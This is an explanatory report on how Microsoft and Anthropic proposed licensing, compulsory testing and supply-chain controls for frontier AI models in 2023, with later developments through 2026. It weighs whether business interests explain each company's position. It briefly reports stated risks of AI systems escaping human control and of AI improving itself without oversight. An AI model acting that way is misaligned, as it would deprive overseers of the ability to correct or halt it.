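# What AI companies said about licensing AI models in 2023, and whether their business interests explain it

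## What an AI license would be, and how the question reached Congress in 2023

In 2023 members of the US Congress debated whether a company should need a government license to build or release the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Such a license would be like the approval a drug maker needs from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. It would be unrelated to the software and copyright licenses that let others use a company's code.

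AI companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor, called for it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, asked for mandatory safety tests and controls on the supply chain from chipmaking equipment to finished models. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models, defended publishing models for anyone to download. Critics suspected that the companies calling for licensing wanted protection from competitors.

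### Models, weights and computing power

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data such as text from much of the internet, that other people can use to build many applications. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which could draft a letter, write computer code or answer a shop's customers. Frontier models are the foundation models that are among the most capable of their time, so which models qualify changes from year to year. In 2023, Microsoft called these "highly capable" models.

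This generality is the main reason anyone proposed licensing the model itself and not only the products made with it. Jason Matheny, president of the policy research organization RAND, told a House committee in June 2023 that with large foundation models, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use ...", and that testing before deployment therefore becomes essential (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

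Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts billions of these numbers so that its predictions improve slightly. The finished weights are stored as computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, which may remove its safety behavior.

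Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023, but its terms restricted some uses, so the release did not meet the formal definition of open source. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on company-controlled servers and let customers send requests to the model, an arrangement that lets a company monitor how people use its model and withdraw it. After an open release, neither the company nor a government can recall the copies, so any control over the release has to be applied beforehand.

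Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Matheny suggested 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, as an example of a size that companies should have to report. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token (a word or a piece of one). The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a hundredth of Matheny's figure. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

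### From disclosure to licensing

A government has several options between leaving a company alone and forbidding it to train a model. They differ in what the company must do and, more importantly, in what the government can stop.

| Form of control | What the firm must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or hand over information, such as test results and known risks | Nothing, though it can punish a firm that hides or falsifies the information |
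| Registration | Tell the government that a model or a training run exists | A model or run that the firm has not registered; it cannot turn down a proper registration |
| Compulsory testing | Put the model through required safety tests and report the results | The release of an untested model, and of a model that fails if the law makes passing a condition |
| License to release | Obtain approval before selling the model or publishing its weights | Any release, and further sales if the agency can revoke the license |
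| License to train | Obtain approval before the training run begins | The creation of the model |

Most 2023 proposals combined two or more of these. Matheny's, for instance, included a duty to report very large training runs and models (a form of registration), risk assessments before training, and safety evaluations before deployment. Matheny also wanted federal contracts to require cloud computing providers to verify their customers' identities before those customers trained large models, a check that banks call "know your customer".

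Compulsory testing becomes a license to release, whatever the law calls it, if a company has to wait for an official to decide whether its results are good enough. It remains only a test if the law fixes a pass mark in advance and a company that reaches it may go ahead. An agency deciding whether to license training could examine the company's security, its plans and the size of the training run, but not the model's behavior, because the model would not exist yet. But licensing training would let the agency act against dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights.

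Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked the witnesses at the House hearing on June 22, 2023 about the choice between registration and licensing. Hendrix records her saying that licensing "is giving permission", while registration would still let the government oversee models and prevent harm. Lofgren preferred registration, mostly because Congress knew so little. The technology was moving fast, its creators did not fully understand the largest models, and she feared that Congress or the agencies would make mistakes. She called the prospect of licensing "very daunting" and thought outside parties might audit the models under registration.

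Her worry was well founded, because an agency that grants and refuses licenses needs a standard for what is safe enough, and in 2023 no agreed standard existed for foundation models. A register doesn't need one, but Lofgren expected too much of registration when she said that it would allow the government to prevent harm. An agency that learns from its register about a dangerous model still needs some other legal power to stop it.

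Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard University who had led work on machine learning accountability at Twitter, answered her. Chowdhury objected to making everybody get a license, saying that college and high school students wanted to use these models for experiments and for fun, and that onerous rules would stop them. But she said a certain scale of impact, which she described by the number of people using a product, "maybe would trigger licensing".

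Neither Chowdhury's test nor a training-compute threshold would require the students to get a license, but the two work differently. A company knows how many users it has only after release, so Chowdhury's test suits a license that a product must obtain as it grows. It would miss a dangerous model that has few users so far. A compute threshold can cover that model before release, but it may also cover one that hardly anyone will ever use.

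### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months lawmakers were holding hearings on it. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. According to a client summary of the hearing by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), Altman also proposed a new agency to issue the licenses, a set of safety standards and independent audits. He said that a threshold based on computing power might be easiest, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or creating novel biological agents.

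Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether an agency should be able to issue and revoke licenses. Altman said yes, and so did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. Christina Montgomery of IBM said existing regulators could do the work. Marcus favored a review like the FDA's, in which the developer must show that the benefits outweigh the harm. When Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture and warned that weak rules might do little except keep small companies out. Altman said in answer to the same question that the burden should fall on a small set of companies and should not slow down smaller models.

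The other companies set out their positions over the following months. On May 25, Microsoft published a policy paper that called for licensing highly capable models and the data centers that run them. At the House hearing of June 22, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, argued for regulating the final uses of AI. On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, to test their models before release and to protect unreleased weights. The commitments did not require companies to get licenses. On July 25, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman.

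In early September, the senators who led that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal (a Connecticut Democrat) and Josh Hawley (a Missouri Republican), published an outline for a law that included licensing by an independent body. On September 13, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of a series of closed forums on AI. The guests included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and IBM.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the number that Matheny had offered in June, along with the results of their safety tests. Companies had to inform the government but did not need its consent, so the order amounted to registration and disclosure. On December 5, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open development of AI. Congress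 did not pass a licensing law that year.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it covers instead of the public. The capture explanation of these events is that AI firms asked for licensing because it would protect them from competitors.

### The legal position in December 2026

No federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new frontier model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service described the order as stopping short of formal licensing and noted that developers could decline to take part.

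The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that a White House economic official had pushed for such language, while others involved had wanted the review to be mandatory. An executive order could not have created a license by itself anyway. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

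The events that followed looked more like licensing than the order did. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that OpenAI limited the release of its new model two weeks later at the administration's request, and that within hours Anthropic announced it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The department lifted its restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July.

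The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a license that Congress never authorized. The center is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of the administration, but the events support much of its description. In June the government kept models off the market, and that power defines a license to release. Companies still have no legal duty to apply, however, and there is no public standard for approval. The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

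Proposals in Congress would now put such a power into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a license because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable, a power that extends to training. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three has become law.

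## Microsoft: licenses for models and for the data centers that run them

Nine days after Sam Altman asked senators for licensing, Microsoft endorsed the idea in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president. The paper describes how licensing might work and includes it in two points of a five-point "blueprint", one on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and one on the models themselves. The other three points cover federal risk-management standards, transparency and public-private partnerships.

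### Applications, models and data centers

Microsoft divided an AI service into layers and proposed a different rule for each, since different companies often run them. For example, OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa. The supercomputer had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Microsoft's data centers then ran the finished model, and customers sent it requests from their own applications without getting a copy of the weights.

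| Layer | Example | Proposed rule | Who would need a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | ChatGPT, or a bank's lending software | Existing law | Nobody |
| Highly capable models | GPT-4 | Safety and security requirements before release, monitoring afterwards | The developer |
| Data centers for those models | The Iowa site | Security standards, customer checks and the power to intervene | The operator |

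Microsoft wanted governments to enforce existing laws on applications of AI. For example, a bank may not reject a mortgage applicant because of race or gender, even if an AI model assesses the applicants. Agencies that oversee drugs or aircraft would continue to do so and would hire AI experts to help.

For AI systems that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic, Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" that would let people switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The government would decide which systems needed a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, act with some autonomy and could do large-scale harm. A chatbot that answers a power company's customers would not need one. Systems that needed a brake could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators could step in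 if a system's own brake failed.

### Which models would need a license

Microsoft argued for licensing models because their abilities are hard to predict. Larger models had gained abilities that nobody foresaw, and even after rigorous testing, the company had sometimes learned what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. Microsoft also argued that the public should not have to rely on developers to restrain themselves, because some would underestimate the dangers and others would use AI as a weapon. But if testing misses abilities that users later discover, an official who approves a model before release will miss them too. Microsoft's experience therefore supports monitoring models after release at least as strongly as it supports licensing them.

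The license would cover only a small number of very advanced models, which are difficult to define. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on training compute, which it called "one tractable proxy" for a model's capabilities. It expected this measure to become less useful as algorithms improved, so regulators would move "in short order" to a threshold based on capabilities. A model would meet that threshold if it was highly capable in areas that matter for safety and security, or if it represented a breakthrough that researchers need to understand before they go further.

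Microsoft gave no figure for the compute threshold, though the figure would have decided who needed a license. Meta could have published Llama 2 without approval under the threshold of 10^26 operations that Jason Matheny suggested in June, but it would have needed approval for the largest Llama 2 model if the threshold were 5 × 10^23.

A capability threshold also would not have worked for all of Microsoft's license conditions. One condition was advance notice of large training runs, which would still have needed a compute figure because no one can test a model's capabilities before training it.

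### What license holders would have to do

A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. The developer's staff and outside experts would test the model before release. Microsoft also envisaged "multiple checkpoints along the way" and monitoring after release. How freely the developer could release the model would depend on the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could manage it. Because Microsoft set no pass mark, it was proposing a license and not only a compulsory test.

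The license was also meant to make developers keep the regulator informed of anything that affected safety, and to give governments with similar aims a basis for cooperating. Microsoft noted that moving model weights across borders was "currently trivial", so one country's license could not control a model that somebody had copied abroad.

Microsoft added the data center license to make the model license enforceable. A file of weights is easy to hide, but in 2023 training a highly capable model took thousands of specialized chips in a purpose-built data center. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture to get a license. It might also have to show that it complied with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Microsoft compared the idea to the regulation of telecommunications networks.

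The operator would then have continuing duties. It would protect the models from attack and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator. It could help enforce export controls as they changed. It would also need to be able to intervene in AI that controlled critical infrastructure.

A data center operator would also have to know its customers. Banks must verify identities, judge how risky each customer is and watch for suspicious transactions, because criminals need banks to launder money. Developers of powerful models similarly need data centers. An operator that knew its customers could help the regulator confirm that a developer had the right licenses, and Microsoft suggested that operators might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. The regulator would then hear about a run from both the developer and the operator, so a developer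 that wanted to conceal one would need an operator willing to conceal it too.

The check is weaker for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centers, because the regulator would get both the developer's and the data center operator's information from the same company.

For sensitive uses, someone would also have to check the people using the finished model. This might be the developer, the application maker or the data center operator, and Microsoft left open who would collect and keep the data. Microsoft called the whole scheme "KY3C", short for know your cloud, your customers and your content. Knowing your cloud meant that developers had to use licensed data centers. Knowing your content meant labeling AI-generated video and audio, which has little to do with licensing.

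### One model from training run to release

A start-up that wanted to train a model above the threshold and sell access to it would first need a licensed data center, which it could rent or build. The regulator could stop the project by refusing the data center a license, without looking at the start-up's plans.

The start-up then notifies the regulator of the training run. It is unclear whether it must also wait for an answer. The text of Microsoft's blueprint describes a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, which suggests that the regulator could forbid the training. But in a chart of the same proposal, the developer's license covers only deployment, and the data center holds the license for training. In that version, the start-up only has to register the training run by notifying the regulator.

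Microsoft did not explain whether the start-up, when it next reaches the checkpoints, has to pause at each one until the regulator agrees to the next stage or only has to file a report. The regulator can halt a half-trained model only if the start-up has to pause.

When training ends, the start-up's testers and outside experts look for dangerous abilities. Say they find that the model can help an amateur break into a company's network. The start-up trains the model to refuse such requests, tests it again and applies to release it. The regulator's power is clearest at this stage. It could refuse the application, or allow some uses and forbid others, since Microsoft proposed to license deployment "for permitted uses".

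With approval, the start-up sells access to the model from a licensed data center and monitors it. The start-up could hardly publish the weights, because other people would run copies on unlicensed computers that it could not monitor. Microsoft's conditions for models above the threshold therefore come close to a ban on open release, although Microsoft did not propose one.

If the model later proves dangerous, the start-up can withdraw it. If the model controls critical infrastructure, the data center operator can also intervene. Microsoft did not describe how a regulator might revoke a license, though Altman had supported giving regulators that power.

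### Signs of self-interest

Microsoft would have needed licenses for its data centers, and its partner OpenAI would have needed them for its models. Microsoft offered to help write these rules by sharing its "specialized knowledge" so that governments could set the threshold, and by helping them define the license requirements. It also promised to support enforcement. Regulatory capture often begins with this kind of advice, because officials who rely on a company to explain its technology may come to see the risks as the company does. But governments did need the help, because few people outside the leading developers had tested a frontier model in 2023.

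Other passages are harder to explain by Microsoft's business interests. Microsoft wrote that licensed infrastructure for critical systems did not have to belong to a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies, including Microsoft, that run enormous networks of data centers. A power company, for example, could build its own and have it licensed. Under the proposal, developers could choose among several licensed vendors, and most AI models would not be covered. Microsoft also supported a public pool of computing power for university researchers.

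How much these assurances mean depends on the standards. If the security requirements called for a large staff of specialists, a power company could apply for a license but would be unable to get one. Microsoft didn't specify the standards and offered to help write them, so nobody could check in 2023 its promise that anyone could qualify.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The senators' outline, which Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and state attorneys general might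 have shared in enforcement. The outline contained no compute threshold.

Under this scheme, a company with the right programs in place would apply for a license. One license might have covered several of a developer's models, though the outline is too brief to be sure. Microsoft's proposed regulator, by contrast, would have judged each model.

The plans differed more on facial recognition. Microsoft had left most applications to existing law, but the senators would have required a license for a facial recognition model however little computing power went into it. The senators did not propose licenses for data centers. Unlike Microsoft's licensing plan, theirs included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. These were meant to address capture by limiting the "revolving door", in which people move between an agency and the companies it regulates.

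### Smith's testimony in September 2023

Smith supported most of the outline when he testified before the senators' subcommittee on September 12. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the outline "a strong and positive step" and backed licensing by an independent body. He also accepted more legal liability. The senators wanted to make clear that Section 230, the law that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. Smith agreed that Congress should replace it for AI with something that fitted the technology better. The concession may have been small, since many lawyers already doubted that Section 230 protected the output of AI models.

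Smith asked mainly for additions to the framework. He again argued for licensing data center operators and making them check their customers. He wanted the framework to say more about how government could use AI, for example in health care and education. He also told Congress to consider how licensing would affect open-source models, which the licensing part of the blueprint had not mentioned.

Smith and the senators agreed less than it seemed, because they meant different things by "safety brakes." Smith praised the framework for recognizing the need for safety brakes, meaning a way to shut down AI that controls something like a power grid. The senators had used the term for consumer protections, such as telling people that AI had made a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

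Smith was clearer about the license itself when senators questioned him. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether it would be a license to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Smith answered that "mostly" it should be a license to deploy. He said developers might also have to disclose when a training run began and ended, so that an oversight body could follow it. This matches the blueprint's chart better than its text, because the government would know about the training but would approve only the release.

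Ossoff then asked who would have to apply if Microsoft put a GPT model into its Office software. Smith thought the model would need the license before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. He compared this to Boeing, which needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new plane before an airline can fly it. International standards helped aviation regulators work together, and Smith hoped for the same in AI.

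When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its expertise could make the same mistake.

Smith had no complete answer to Ossoff's question about less powerful models. He imagined a university researcher building an open-source model that does only four things well and needs little computing power, yet someone could use it to create the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on computing power would miss that model. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models, and Smith did not want a license that only a few large companies could obtain. He said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centers so that open-source models could run there without enabling such harm. Those controls would not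 affect copies run elsewhere.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed out at the same hearing that even very large models fit on a USB drive. He thought governments could regulate how people use and deploy models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers could train them in another country. Microsoft's data center license has the same weakness if other countries do not adopt it.

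In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said that one agency could not deal with every harm. He said the FDA, for instance, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI that drug makers use. He also spoke of licenses for the highest-risk applications, which was closer to the senators' position than the blueprint had been.

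Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, was more skeptical. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking exercises. Most of the license conditions that Microsoft and the senators proposed were of this type. Hartzog wanted Congress to ban some systems, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places.

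Two exchanges bear on Microsoft's motives. Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for the company's Bing chatbot from 13 and to verify users' ages. Smith would not commit to a higher age. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith replied that he was not asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation. Hawley objected that no such obligation existed. Microsoft would have lost users by raising the age limit, but it could support a future license without giving anything up immediately.

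Later Smith described how licensed data centers might fit into export controls. If the government had concerns about a country but still wanted American technology there, he said, it could let Nvidia export chips to that country, provided that the chips went to a trusted company with a licensed data center that checked its customers. Microsoft would have been an obvious candidate. A data center license would then give its holder access to foreign markets, the clearest commercial advantage in anything Smith proposed at the hearing.

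### Microsoft's position in 2025 and 2026

When Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025, he had other requests. He urged lawmakers to speed up federal permits for the energy projects that AI needed and to open more government data for training, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he again described AI as a stack of three layers and put Microsoft's spending on the infrastructure layer at more than $80 billion that fiscal year.

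Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a new bill in September 2025, this one with a compute threshold. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation program. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the penalty for deploying a model without taking part would have been $1 million a day.

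In 2026 Microsoft voluntarily agreed to let American and British government bodies test its frontier models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. After the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June, Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. Smith thought that the government had been right to act on a cybersecurity risk and that frontier models needed assessment before release, but he objected that officials had only one tool, which wasn't designed for the purpose. He also advised them not to be "heavy-handed". By October he wanted global rules, with an emergency brake for developers and reports of incidents, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft president says AI faces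 fewer safety rules than milk*.

Microsoft's latest position dates from December 8, 2026. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a white paper that builds on the 2023 blueprint, called for mandatory government testing before release at the "true frontier" and proposed wider know-your-customer duties. In *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, Constantin (2026) reported that Microsoft wanted the government to be able to halt the release of any frontier model it considered too dangerous, and that Smith hoped for a law in the first half of 2027.

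Together, the mandatory test and the power to halt a release would work much like a license to deploy, because a developer would have to submit its model and officials could keep it off the market. But unlike a license applicant, who has to wait for permission, the developer could release its model once testing was complete if officials did nothing.

Some of the new proposals go further than anything in the blueprint. Smith wanted to bar private companies from building AI to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. He also asked lawmakers to consider limiting the compute companies could use at the frontier. But Constantin reported that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. In 2023 Smith had only told Congress to think about the effect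 on open source.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thought that Microsoft's "sudden push for rules" looked like an attempt to stop smaller rivals from catching up. But Microsoft had asked for licensing three and a half years earlier, so the push was not sudden, and the exemption would spare many of those rivals the testing. Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI should perhaps be in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft. If Congress adopted that idea, Microsoft would lose some of its most valuable business.

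## Anthropic: compulsory tests and control of the supply chain

Two months after Microsoft published its blueprint, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different plan to the Senate. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) recommended that the government secure the AI supply chain, require new models to pass safety tests, and fund research into testing. He did not propose a license, but under his plan no developer could sell a model until it had passed the tests, which is hard to distinguish from a license requirement.

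### Why biology came first

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already occurring. He thought people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction within two or three years, and that autonomous systems might later escape human control. He asked senators to concentrate on the dangers two or three years away because they were close and severe. Dealing with them would also be practice for the more distant ones.

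Amodei's main example was the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone use biology to cause harm. Some of the knowledge this requires is not on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. The study found that 2023 models could supply some of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that later models would supply the rest without safeguards in place.

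He based this forecast on the speed of progress. By his estimate, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and training methods became about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these estimates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years. But they measure what goes into a model, and nobody could calculate from them when a model would master a particular part of biology. The senators also had to take the study largely on trust, because Anthropic kept the details for private briefings. Amodei's timing proved reasonable. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

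### The links of the supply chain

Amodei thought that a malicious group could train a dangerous model itself, steal one from an AI company or adapt one that somebody had published. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines would make training harder, and security rules for AI companies would make theft harder.

The supply chain starts with chipmaking equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chipmakers use this equipment to make GPUs and other chips. Very few companies can build the most advanced machines, so a government can control the supply by controlling a few exporters. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei noted that governments had taken steps of this kind and proposed no specific new rule for equipment or chips, so he was mostly supporting existing policy.

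Anthropic had been more specific in June, in its response to a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) suggested that the government might keep a registry of who received cutting-edge AI chips and how they used them. The registry could serve some of the same purpose as Microsoft's customer checks, since officials could use it to spot a developer gathering thousands of chips before training began.

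Senator Hawley asked Amodei whether the United States should restrict components made in China. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amodei replied that he knew little about this and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places. He also wanted the country to build chip factories faster, because a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan. But he guessed that moving production would take five to seven years, which would be too late to help with the first serious dangers, since he expected those in two or three.

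A trained model is the last part of the supply chain and by far the easiest to move, since its weights are only files. Amodei wanted the law to hold frontier developers, including Anthropic, to strict cybersecurity standards for storing their models. In its NTIA comment, Anthropic also recommended requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, so that a single dishonest employee could not copy them. It suggested that the government might track exports of weights for models above a certain level of capability.

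Amodei wrote that models were vulnerable to "export" through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". An uncontrolled release is any release after which the developer can no longer control who has the weights. It can be a leak, such as the one in March 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given them to researchers. It can also be deliberate publication, which has the same effect on export controls as theft, because people in countries that cannot buy the chips can download the finished model. The only rule Amodei attached to this link in the supply chain concerned storage. Secure storage does not stop a company from publishing its own weights, so he left deliberate publication to the tests.

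### Tests during training and before release

Amodei proposed a "testing and auditing regime" that would require new models to pass a battery of safety tests. Developers would test a model at regular checkpoints during training, to catch dangerous abilities early, and again before release. The tests would prioritize national security risks, including misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. Other tests could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, or measure whether a model could escape its operators' control.

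Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House four days earlier that they would do some of this testing. Amodei said that a law could go further by making the tests compulsory "for all models" and requiring models to pass before deployment. He can hardly have meant literally all models, because he also described the regime as one for "new and more powerful models", but he gave senators no threshold for which models it would cover.

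The NTIA comment came closer to one. Anthropic argued that regulators should judge models by what they can do, since rules based on compute alone would cover too many models or too few. It thought a training run of 10^26 operations could trigger a review until good tests of capability existed. Jason Matheny suggested the same number to Congress later that month. Amodei's estimate of progress shows why the company called this a stopgap. If training methods double in efficiency every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2025, a quarter of the threshold.

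Anthropic also wanted developers to register runs of that size with the government before starting them. The confidential registration might include the model's size, the computing power, the expected completion date, a safety plan and the procedure for halting the run. The company didn't propose that developers wait for an answer before starting. However, it listed "safety verification" of large new runs as a further possibility. If the government did the verifying, registration could become something like a license to train.

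Amodei warned the senators that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He explained that developers had trouble controlling AI systems even when they made safety a priority, so many models might fail to meet the standards. He hoped that companies would compete to be the first to deploy the next generation safely. Still, his warning was unusual for the head of an AI company, because a slowdown would also have delayed Anthropic's own products.

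### Open models

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Blumenthal asked the witnesses about open models, using Meta's LLaMA as his example. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei said open source is good for most sciences, small and medium-sized models are not seriously dangerous, and even the open models released so far carry relatively limited risks. He was "not sure" he objected to those, but he was concerned about where larger releases were heading.

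He reminded the senators that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or change the copies. He thought there might be ways to publish a model so that people could not easily remove its safeguards, and wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to find them. He also considered "open source" a misleading name for releases by companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and thought these companies should have different obligations from small developers.

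Another witness, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, had suggested that the immediate fix was to stop releasing large pretrained models. Amodei's tests could have had a similar effect on the most capable models, although he did not ask for a ban. Anthropic had written that auditors must be able to fine-tune a model (train it further) to learn what it would do if someone fine-tuned it with bad intentions. If a week of extra training removed a model's refusals of dangerous requests, a regulator might have accepted the model as a monitored online service but rejected it as a download. Meta would then have had to keep the model on its own servers or make it safe against such training, which nobody in 2023 knew how to do.

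### Paying for better tests

Amodei admitted that nobody could yet run such tests reliably. He told the senators that it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behavior without first releasing it widely, which is what creates the risk. Anthropic told the NTIA that one multiple-choice test of social bias had taken seven doctoral students and a professor six months to build. Red teaming, in which experts try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, cannot prove that the model has no weaknesses.

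Amodei therefore asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, and suggested that it oversee the tests. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public program that would give researchers access to computing power. Some of them could then work on testing without depending on a company's money.

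The parts of the plan were meant to support one another. Control of the supply chain would slow rival countries and give the United States "breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly without losing its lead. Strict regulation would also need research on measurement, because without it, Amodei said at the hearing, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

The dependence was also a weakness, because the breathing room would have shrunk if China had developed its own advanced chips or somebody had stolen the weights of an American model. Congress would then have come under pressure to relax the tests. The timing was also a problem, because Amodei wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and they would rest on a science that he described as "in its infancy".

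### Whether a compulsory test is a license

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on them. Amodei clearly proposed the experiments, but whether he also proposed the license depends on who would decide, under his proposal, that a model has passed.

He compared AI models to "cars or airplanes", which American law regulates in different ways. A carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior government approval, but an airplane maker needs FAA certification first. Regulating AI models like cars would have created a compulsory test, while regulating them like airplanes would have created a license.

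Amodei's answers at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing suggest that he wanted AI models regulated like airplanes. He said the tests before release should include some by third parties and by national security experts in government. A developer that must satisfy government experts effectively needs the government's permission. He called the best case "basically prior restraint", and he wanted people who could judge the benefits and dangers of a particular model, which is close to what the FDA does with a drug.

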